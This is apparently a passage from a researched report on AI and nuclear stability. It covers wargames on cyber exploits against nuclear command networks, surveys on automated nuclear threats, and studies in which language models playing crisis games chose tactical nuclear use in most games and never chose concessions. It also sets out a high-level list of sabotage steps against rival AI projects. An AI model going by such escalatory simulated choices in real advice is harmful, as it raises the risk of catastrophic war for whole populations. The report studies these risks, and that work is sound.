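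In the players' discussions, both rooms wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and sensors to the region but worried that Purple's warning software would misclassify this as preparation to attack. Players who knew about Purple's AI thought this error unlikely. Wars are rare and extra surveillance is common, so a program trained on past events should rate the harmless explanation as more likely. The earlier example of a program trained on quiet years gave the opposite result because its training data included almost no cases of launchers leaving their garages in peacetime. Both conclusions can be right, since the risk of error depends on how often the training data include the same movement without a war.

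### A weapon against the rival's launch orders

In the CSIS games, the players who knew least struck hardest, but in a much larger set of games, confidence was the greater danger. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes these games, which involved 580 players in 115 teams at locations including the US Naval War College, Norway and Argentina. About 71% of the players were American. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had taken over a disputed border region. In a second crisis, which 97 teams played, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

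The organisers varied two facts at random. Some teams had an exploit, a cyber weapon that would probably stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some teams learned that the rival had the same weapon against their own NC3, and these teams had no clear way to fix the vulnerability. The table gives the share of teams that took each action.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Cyber attack on rival's NC3, first crisis | Cyber attack on rival's NC3, second crisis | Nuclear use, second crisis |
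|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About 23% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had no exploit | Just over 30%, counting both groups without an exploit | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had no exploit | As above | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, but 38 of 115 put their nuclear forces on alert. In the second crisis, 79 of 97 went on alert, including almost 90% of the teams with an exploit. Teams that had only the vulnerability were the least likely to go on alert.

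Nine teams used nuclear weapons in the second crisis, and all nine had an exploit. About half of all teams had one, so if exploits made no difference, the chance that all nine would have one is about 1 in 500. The gap between 21% and 11% comes from only a handful of teams and could easily be due to chance, as could the gap in alerts during the first crisis.

The vulnerable teams mostly reasoned that if the rival had already broken into their network, their own launch order might fail, and they would have started a nuclear war without being able to fight it. One player had "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real". This reasoning differs from the usual fear, which is that a government will fire its weapons before it loses the ability to do so. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first crisis and 48% in the second said it had made them more restrained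 about nuclear weapons.

This restraint may not carry over fully to the 60 launchers. A broken command network can stop a first strike as well as a retaliatory one, but a launcher that State A can find can still fire until it is hit. State B would therefore have a stronger reason to fire early than the vulnerable teams did. Even so, the result is consistent with the threshold argument, in which State B's fear raises the danger of waiting but does not protect it from retaliation if it attacks.

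Those who hold an exploit do believe it offers such protection. In their plans for the second crisis, 43 teams wrote explicitly about destroying or disabling the rival's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 meant to use a cyber attack on its NC3, and 19 of the 39 combined this with other means such as air strikes. Players also saw the exploit as covert and less provocative than bombing, although the rival might have taken a sudden loss of contact with its missiles as the start of a first strike.

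Players trusted the exploit more than its description justified. Schneider and colleagues described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical words, including the same doubts about how long the effect would last. Many vulnerable teams still planned to repair their networks, and just over 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans for the second crisis. Having a nuclear expert did not clearly make teams more cautious. Six of the 48 teams with an expert used nuclear weapons, compared with three of the other 49, though these numbers are too small to show that experts made nuclear use more likely.

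Teams that had both the exploit and the vulnerability were more careful only at first. In the first crisis they used the exploit about half as often as teams with no vulnerability, but in the second crisis almost all of them used it. Many suggested that their own vulnerability pressured them to use it. One team assumed that its network was already compromised and planned the cyber attack to buy time and prevent a nuclear attack. Fear did lead to pre-emption here, but through a cyber attack on the command network.

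Fear also led some vulnerable teams to loosen control of their own weapons. They delegated launch authority to lower commanders or planned to automate it, and sometimes told the rival about this to make it doubt the value of its exploit. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on its NC3, even if no nuclear weapon had landed. Under that order, a cyber attack that the attacker thought mild could have started a nuclear war.

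The games had no live opponent and each crisis consisted of a single decision, so teams never learned whether the exploit worked or how the rival responded. Schneider and her colleagues also made the exploit much more powerful than any real cyber weapon was likely to be, to see whether even an extreme case would change behaviour. A real government would have less reason to be confident that an exploit would work against a network with many nodes and routes. The exploit also did not involve AI, so applying the result to State A's tracking system depends on an analogy. The exploit and the tracking system could each persuade a government that it can disarm its rival, but a cyber weapon is easier to use secretly than missiles aimed at 60 launchers.

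### Threats that a computer would carry out

A government might automate its launches because it fears for its command network, as some of the vulnerable teams did, or because it wants to frighten others. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether automation does frighten others. British respondents were asked to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. In one version, Putin made no explicit nuclear threat. In another, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon and kept the final decision himself. In the third, he announced that a computer would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. British and American intelligence confirmed the order in both versions with an explicit threat.

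The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public. After the vague warning, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored it, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Automating the threat raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by a further 12 percentage points and the estimated chance of an accidental launch by about 13 points. It also raised the share who strongly opposed defying the threat from 10.9% to 20%.

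The wording may have exaggerated these effects, since it said a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. A second survey, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, left that sentence out. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer significant.

The third survey, in October 2024, is the most relevant to government decisions because its respondents were 117 members of the British parliament. They put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after the vague warning, 38.5% after the explicit threat with a human in charge, and 39.1% after the automated threat. The last two figures are too close to tell apart. Automation also had no significant effect on their estimate of accidents. But support for defying Russia was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated, or about ten of the 117 members.

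The politicians therefore became more cautious without thinking nuclear use more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine and given more weight to the worst outcome. They also suggest politicians might find it easier to justify backing down from a computer. The first explanation resembles worst-case interpretation by State B's planners. The survey can't show which explanation is right. Each member also answered all three versions, which may have drawn attention to the differences between them.

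In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz described their results for a wider audience in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026). They write that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. The 2025 figures support both claims for the first public survey, but for members of parliament they support only the greater willingness to back down. The article also distinguishes Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built to guarantee retaliation, from an automated system built to protect a conquest. A rival could find the two hard to tell apart, since both would launch without waiting for a political leader.

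In these surveys, fear made people more willing to concede, which gives some support to Powell's point that a frightened state may prefer giving way to striking first. But respondents could not choose a pre-emptive attack, and Russia had stated its threat openly, so they did not have to infer what its AI was for. An explicit nuclear threat also made respondents more hostile than the vague warning did. It increased their sense that Russia was dangerous and their support for military spending, and reduced their support for nuclear disarmament.

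### AI models as players

Experienced officials are hard to recruit, so researchers have begun to use AI models as players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) against each other and against copies of themselves. Over 21 games and 329 turns, the models led two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each turn, both sides assessed their rival, forecast its next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

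At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller weapons for attacking military targets, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, which a random accident built into the game raised to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

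The study's forecasts bear most directly on how a state reads its rival. On Payne's scale of actions, which ended at 1,000, GPT-5.2 on average expected rivals to be 43 points milder than they were, Gemini expected them to be 55 points harsher, and Claude was off by only 6. The models misjudged rivals in different directions even though they played under the same rules, so AI players don't share one typical way of reading an enemy.

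The design pushed the models towards escalation. In each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won the game. The scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes, such as the overthrow of the government, so the effect of the deadline can't be separated from the effect of the higher stakes. In the scenario about fear of a first strike, Payne told the models that the rival was preparing a massive nuclear attack, that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and that success required decisive nuclear action. Those instructions set the chance of attack close to 100% and make striking first the better option, leaving the models little to infer.

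A different format produced far less nuclear use. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to choose a course of action for a named country. They changed the country and added sentences to produce 9,514 prompts, then gave each model every prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses in total. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of responses. Almost all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its responses.

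Payne's 95% is higher partly because it counts games instead of single choices. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 32 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 48% of games would include it. That is about half of Payne's figure, which suggests that the game itself, the stakes or the influence of earlier moves also mattered. Differences between models don't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5.2 took part in both studies.

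The models chose a nuclear option in 31% of escalation responses when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States, although the situations were otherwise identical. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for only three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Answers also varied when the same prompt was repeated. All five repetitions agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% the same model chose a nuclear option in some repetitions and a non-nuclear one in others.

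League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suggest in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the goals in a wargame may cause much of the escalation. They describe a game about a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with AI players who could write their own moves. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red gained new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

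The second version comes closest to the question about State A's tracking system, because it strengthened one side without telling it to attack. The stronger weapons alone did not cause escalation. But each version had only a few runs, and a tracking system might threaten a rival's ability to retaliate in a way that new tactical weapons don't. League and Dawson accept that they can't separate the effect of goals from the effect of letting players write their own moves. They also mention that Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie instead blame training texts that contain far more about coercion than about calming a crisis. To settle the matter, League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only the goals and the format of the moves.

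Even that experiment would explain the behaviour of AI players better than that of governments. A thousand runs of one model share the same bias, so they don't amount to a thousand independent opinions. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak repeatedly with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Models can also repeat history when they should be reasoning about the situation. In a set of Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened before.

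For the same reason, a model's explanation can seem to confirm a theory. In one of Payne's games, Claude described "a classic security dilemma spiral" and chose to de-escalate. It had almost certainly learned the idea from writing by or about Jervis, so its use of the idea isn't independent evidence that leaders think this way. A model also works only from the text it receives, without a leader's advisers, political opponents or fear of dying.

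Jensen and colleagues could not compare the models with people because they had no human answers to the same scenarios. They cite earlier research on a US–China wargame in which models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts. Newer models have since replaced those that Payne tested. The studies are still useful for judging what an AI adviser might recommend in a crisis, but they are weak evidence of what a Chinese or Russian leader would conclude from an American tracking system.

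### An experiment on inferred intent

None of these studies varied how well an AI system could find or destroy a rival's nuclear forces, and none asked players how likely it was that the rival was planning a first strike. They therefore leave the central claim, that a rival may take an AI capability as a sign of a coming attack, largely untested. But they count against the simplest version, in which a frightened state quickly resorts to nuclear weapons. Schneider's vulnerable teams held back, and the British politicians became more willing to concede. The side that believed it could disarm its rival took the greater risks.

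A direct test could put players in charge of State B and its 60 launchers. The organisers would tell each group that State A's new system could probably find 10%, 50% or 95% of the launchers, choosing the figure at random and keeping everything else the same. Before choosing an action, players would estimate the chance that the system worked and the chance that State A was planning a first strike. They could then wait, send out the launchers, delegate launch authority, concede or attack.

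Asking players for their estimates first would help separate two reasons for the same response. In the earlier calculation, State B's estimate of a planned attack rose only from 2% to 2.4% when it saw State A field the system, but State B still raised the alert because its launchers were easier to destroy. Players who sent out more launchers when facing the 95% system, without becoming more suspicious of State A, would be following that reasoning. Players whose estimates of a planned attack rose steeply with the quality of the system would be treating capability as evidence of intent.

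Such an experiment would need many more people than the CSIS games. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 35% in the share of teams that raise the alert, the organisers would need about 138 teams in each group, more than in all of Schneider's games. Individual estimates are easier to collect. If players' answers had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about 250 people in each group would be enough to detect an average difference of 5 points. Players should come from several nuclear-armed countries, since a Russian officer and an American one may draw different conclusions from the same deployment.

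The organisers could also tell some players that the performance figure came from an independent test and others that State A's officials had announced it. By comparing the group facing a 50% system with the group facing the 95% system, they could test Geist and Lohn's suggestion that a capability that half works is more dangerous than one that plainly works. If the suggestion is right, the 50% group should raise the alert or attack more often.

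## Judging the risk of attack before advanced AI is built

In the examples so far, State A had already deployed its tracking system, and State B had to judge how well it worked. A government may also fear an AI system that its rival hasn't finished. The feared system is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match capable people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. If such a system could make the rival unbeatable, the government might prefer to attack the project before it succeeds.

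### Preventive attack and the commitment problem

A pre-emptive attack responds to a strike that seems imminent, so State B's earlier decisions depended on the chance that State A was planning one. A preventive attack could make sense even if State A had no hostile plan. State B would attack because State A will soon be too strong to resist, and nobody can predict what State A will want then.

Governments and their advisers have considered preventive attacks before. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. American officials also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, although both targets, unlike the United States and China today, had few nuclear weapons or none.

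Promises don't easily remove the motive to attack. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains that a rising state can't credibly promise not to use its future strength, so its rival may fight now even if both would prefer a bargain. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this commitment problem to AI. It cites Powell (2006) as the standard example of a shift in power causing war even when each side knows everything about the other.

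Suppose a disputed territory will bring its owner 100 points a year for five years. If two states fought over it this year, each would have an even chance of holding it for all five years and would lose 20 points in the fighting, so each expects 230 points from war. Sharing the territory equally for five years would give each 250. But both know that State A's AI will make it unbeatable from next year, and State A will then have no reason to keep sharing. Even if State A handed over the whole territory this year, State B would get only 100 points. State B therefore does better by fighting this year, even though it has judged the situation correctly.

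Patell and Guest think advanced AI makes promises of restraint unusually hard to believe. A penalty for breaking a promise may look heavy to a country today but trivial once AI has multiplied its economy. The country's aims may also change, either because new leaders take office or the present ones become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

### When attacking now would pay

State B should attack now if its expected loss from waiting exceeds the cost of war now. If the attack were certain to stop the project, the condition would be:

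*p* × *t* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the project gives State A decisive power, *t* is the chance that State A would then use it to end State B's independence, *L* is State B's loss if that happens, and *C* is its expected loss from attacking. Suppose *L* is 100 and an attack on State A's data centres has a 40% chance of provoking nuclear retaliation, which would also be a loss of 100 for State B, so *C* is 40. If *p* is 0.3 and *t* is 0.5, the expected loss from waiting is 15, so State B waits. If its spies then report that State A's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, *p* might rise to 0.9. The expected loss from waiting would then be 45, so State B would attack.

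A real attack might fail. If it had only a 60% chance of stopping the project, it would remove 27 of the 45 points of expected loss, which is less than the 40 points State B would lose by attacking. State B should then wait even in the more alarming case.

The formula also shows why partial reassurance can be enough. If State A persuaded State B to lower *t* from 0.5 to 0.4, the expected loss in the alarming case would fall from 45 to 36, below the loss from even a perfect attack. Patell and Guest make the same point without the arithmetic. The more a rival doubts that decisive power is possible, that the United States is about to get it, or that its government would use it to destroy other countries, the less American promises have to achieve. If the rival expects to catch up within a few years, the promises also have to hold only until then.

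### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the prospect of attack could keep the peace. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither superpower could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, a state expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate them through AI, so it has good reason not to try. Hendrycks and colleagues believe rivals would feel threatened even if the state did not want to dominate them, because it might lose control of a superintelligence that then endangered everyone.

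The rivals could choose from several steps:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading an AI company's internal messages or hacking its employees' phones |
| Covert sabotage | Using insiders to tamper with a model or its training data, or making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, or disabling a data centre's cooling or power supply |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or the power plants that serve them |
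| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres at once, or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues expect physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. Training runs are hard to predict even without interference, so sabotage can be mistaken for ordinary bad luck. Burying a large data centre would protect it from missiles but not from insiders or hackers, and they estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

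In the example, covert sabotage becomes worthwhile at a much lower expected loss than a missile strike does. Suppose the drawbacks of sabotage for State B, mainly the risk of discovery, amount to only 2, and that it delays the project enough to remove a fifth of the expected loss. If the expected loss is 15, sabotage reduces it by 3, which outweighs the drawbacks. A frightened State B would therefore probably begin with sabotage, and the main danger would be what followed if State A discovered it.

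### The objections from RAND

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr restates their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for attacking.

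Mazarr also doubts that the threat would slow anyone down. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might be able to block the strike, so it would have a reason to hurry through the most dangerous stage. Each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and be ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, but MAIM depends on both sides being ready to do that.

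*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates some of this. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop better cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, and to make the steps of escalation clear so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a wider war. They also propose putting data centres far from cities and inspecting them, perhaps with AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules. They say they are describing a form of deterrence, not advocating attacks. In a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja wrote that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest quote this claim and object that it overlooks the possibility of building such trust deliberately.

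Cyberattacks weaken the objection about hundreds of targets, especially if the feared project occupies one large site. But covert sabotage is hard to use as a deterrent, because it works best when the victim blames bad luck, and a threat deters only if the victim knows about it. State A might lose three training runs to State B's hackers, conclude that its engineers had made mistakes, and start a fourth. If State B revealed what it had done, State A could repair the flaw, as with secret access to a command network, and might also retaliate.

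The threat could also turn a preventive problem into a pre-emptive one. If State A expected State B's missiles to hit its data centres, it would have a new reason to destroy those missiles first, and State B's planners would know this. Inspections are the most promising answer because they would reduce the guessing, but they require the cooperation that MAIM is supposed to make unnecessary.

### What a rival can see of AI progress

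Estimating *p* is hard because much of a rival's progress is invisible. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about many of the dangers but agree that outsiders can't easily judge a rival's AI. In one of the essays, the political scientist Sarah Kreps points out that the important advances lie in datasets, private code and computing clusters, and that a developer can copy or conceal code.

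Hardware is easier to watch. Miles Brundage, another contributor, notes that a few companies supply most advanced chips, and that large training sites need visible construction and a lot of electricity. But a foreign government might not know who was using a data centre or what for. It also couldn't see from outside whether a developer had found an algorithm that got more from the same chips.

Even experts with the same public evidence can disagree widely about how fast AI will advance. In the 2025 collection, Kreps expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast. A planner who had relied on the slower forecast would now be revising *p* sharply upwards, and such a sudden revision is itself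 dangerous.

Poor evidence produces many false alarms when dangerous projects are rare. Suppose one in 100 large training runs would give State A decisive power, and State B's spies recognise 90% of these dangerous runs but wrongly flag 10% of the others. They would flag about 11 harmless runs for every dangerous one, so sabotaging every flagged run would mostly hit harmless ones.

Models that companies use internally but haven't released add to the suspicion. Suppose State B's analysts, judging by State A's public models, expect a dangerous system in 12 months. If the best unreleased models could be three to nine months ahead of the public ones, that system could be only three to nine months away. State B already has reason to suspect such a gap. When Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their encryption discoveries in December 2026, they said researchers had made the discoveries while testing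 unreleased models.

An AI company that withholds a model for safety or commercial reasons may look from abroad as if it is hiding a weapon for its government. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American power. The Pentagon has since given that view some basis by awarding contracts worth up to $200 million each to four leading AI companies.

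Spying can reduce this uncertainty. Brundage cites a RAND finding that leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out the most capable state hackers. With good access to a company's network, State B might see that the feared breakthrough hadn't happened, and stolen models could help it catch up. But as with intrusions into command networks, State A's engineers might interpret the intrusion as preparation for an attack.

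### Would a lead in AI remove a rival's deterrent?

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of superiority. At the lower level, new cyberweapons or drones would let a state subdue its rivals but would not neutralise their nuclear weapons. At the higher level, which they call a "strategic monopoly", AI might leave even a nuclear-armed rival defenceless by finding all its submarines and mobile launchers or by providing a missile defence that stopped all retaliation.

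In his essay for the 2025 collection, Fearon thinks the higher level is very unlikely. Tracking launchers and submarines runs into the limits described earlier, and a disarming strike would also require thousands of uncertain steps to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Fearon argues that even a superintelligence couldn't give a trustworthy probability of success, because it would have no real test data. It also couldn't predict a choice that a general made by tossing a coin in private.

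A threatened state would have other ways to retaliate. It could keep missile submarines in large lakes, out of reach of forces hunting them at sea, or use Poseidon-like torpedoes against a rival with perfect missile defences. It could disconnect its command network more thoroughly from outside systems and use random codes on paper. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear weapons into a rival's territory in advance. This would preserve deterrence, but a government that found a foreign nuclear weapon hidden in one of its cities would probably think a first strike had begun.

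Economic superiority wouldn't solve the attacker's problem either. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A richer State A can still lose if State B cares more about the outcome.

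*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that Fearon is too quick to dismiss superintelligence. Fearon asked how anyone could usefully define something that people can't yet conceive of, and the paper answers that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. It compares people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

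That is a fair warning about the distant future, but it gives a planner no reason to choose a high *p* over a low one. Fearon's argument is more useful for the first years after a breakthrough, because a state would still have to build satellites, interceptors and missiles before its AI could use them. In that time, its rival could move its weapons or build more. This delay weakens the case for an immediate preventive attack, even if State A's software improves very quickly.

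Fearon does accept a smaller danger. If AI made a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, both sides might act on their fear of each other in a severe crisis.

### What leaders believe

A preventive attack depends on leaders' estimate of *p*, so Fearon could be right about the technology but wrong about the risk of war. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents a framework of variables that shape the pressure for preventive war. Patell and Guest place Burdette's work at the low end of published views on how likely such a war is, and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

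Belief in powerful AI is central to the later version of the RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The newsletter Import AI asks whether the race makes war more likely and sums up the study's answer as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". The newsletter adds that telling leaders how much AI may change the world could help them prepare, but could also persuade them that they must not let a rival build powerful AI first.

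There are signs of this belief in Washington. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!". But Mazarr thinks neither the US nor the Chinese government expects a sudden, decisive defeat. American officials assume the US is ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly over many steps, so no single moment would give one country complete control.

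This is reassuring about the present, but it describes two governments when neither believes it is losing. Rendall and colleagues give other reasons for doubting that either would attack. Many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power starting a war over harmless-looking activity in a data centre. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think that AI visibly and rapidly improving itself could provoke a similar reaction. Taiwan adds to the risk because its factories produce a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a crisis over the island would also affect AI development.

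### How racing raises nuclear risk

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to AGI would make nuclear war more likely even if neither side planned a preventive attack. Governments would rush AI into their armed forces, which would leave less time for decisions in a crisis. A weaker state that was falling behind might automate part of its nuclear launch process, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. The two sides could also disagree about who was ahead, and each might enter a confrontation expecting to win.

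Kreps argues instead for speed, because she thinks the greatest danger comes from the long period when states know powerful AI is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She argues that a faster, more open race would shorten that period, and that AGI might then help governments predict how others would interpret their actions. Brundage replies that competition encourages developers to neglect safety and security, and that the strategic situation could change within weeks. If a state believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent, the "perceived imperative to strike first" could become overwhelming.

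The disagreement is partly about how much racing raises the annual risk of war. Suppose the uncertain period would last ten years without a race, with a 1% chance of war each year. The total risk would be about 9.6%. If racing shortened the period to three years but raised the annual risk to 4%, the total would be about 11.5%. Racing would be safer only if the annual risk stayed below about 3.3%. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, and racing states have strong reasons to hide their progress.

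States can still be tempted to race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a simple game to set out the reasoning of those who favour racing. If neither state races, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both do better if neither races than if both do.

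Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because it leaves out much of the harm that racing does to the racer, including the risk of nuclear war. Suppose this harm lowers a racing state's payoff by 1.5. Racing alone is then worth 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so a state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. If the rival races, joining in is worth 0.5 and staying out is worth 0, so the race continues. The outcome now depends on what each state expects the other to do.

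*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding shared dangers to its model, such as misuse or the spread of AI to other states and groups, could create conditions for cooperation. Such a model can show how incentives interact, but not how large Chinese or American leaders think the dangers are.

Those leaders at least began to discuss AI directly when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and they told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). If the channel works, each government can ask the other about a suspicious project before deciding whether to sabotage it.

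## Choosing what to disclose, restrict and promise

A channel for talks helps only if each government has something to offer. State A's tracking system affects three of State B's estimates: how many launchers would survive a first strike, how likely State A is to be planning one, and how much State B would lose by waiting for more evidence. A measure can change how much State B would lose by waiting without changing how many launchers would survive. If State A moved its missiles from ten minutes' flight away to two hours' flight away, a long campaign might still destroy as many launchers as before, but State B could wait much longer before sending the launchers out of their garages.

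| Measure | What it mainly changes | Can the rival check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-control pledge | Belief about intent, slightly | Hardly |
| Promise to leave NC3 alone | Survivors able to receive an order | Only by catching a breach |
| Limits on sensors and nearby weapons | Survivors and the cost of waiting | Mostly |
| Notice of exercises | Belief about intent | Yes |
| Agreement on incidents | Belief about intent after an accident | Yes, once something has happened |
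| Fail-safe review | Risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch | Only if the owner shares the results |
| More launchers, decoys, hardened communications | Survivors and the cost of waiting | Partly |

A government planning a first strike would readily make a promise that didn't put it at a disadvantage, so State B learns little from such a promise. Suppose 1,000 governments have fielded a tracking system and 24 of them are planning a first strike. If 90% of the 24 and 95% of the others would make a certain promise, it should lower State B's estimate of the chance that a government is planning a strike only from 2.4% to 2.3%. If keeping the promise would cripple an attack, perhaps 20% of the would-be attackers and half of the others would make it, and the estimate would fall to 1.0%.

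### Human-control pledges

Most diplomacy on AI and nuclear weapons has concerned the human-control pledge, a state's promise that people, not AI, will decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made this pledge in 2022, promising human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use (Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). That wording covers warning and advice as well as the launch. The US State Department included similar language in its 2023 draft declaration on military AI but dropped it from the published version, which about 60 countries have endorsed.

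In September 2024, China did not sign a non-binding text on human control at a Seoul summit that involved nearly 100 countries (Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024)). Two months later in Lima, Xi and Biden affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House statement, quoted in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*). Their agreement is narrower than the 2022 promise, which also covered the information that leaders use to decide. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such an agreement, call it a valuable first step.

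The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution from December 2025, is the broadest text. It demands human control and oversight of entire nuclear command systems, including any AI in them, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies to that effect. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026).

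Three of the opponents had therefore voted against a principle they had already announced as their own policy. The American delegation opposed a companion resolution on military AI because, it said, the resolution might lead to a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the nuclear vote as part of the same outlook. A rival would be wrong to take the vote as a sign of plans for automatic launches. In their reports for the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", and Russia wrote that human judgement plays a decisive role.

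The newest pledge covers more than nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). "Involvement" could mean anything from a president weighing the evidence to a duty officer pressing a button.

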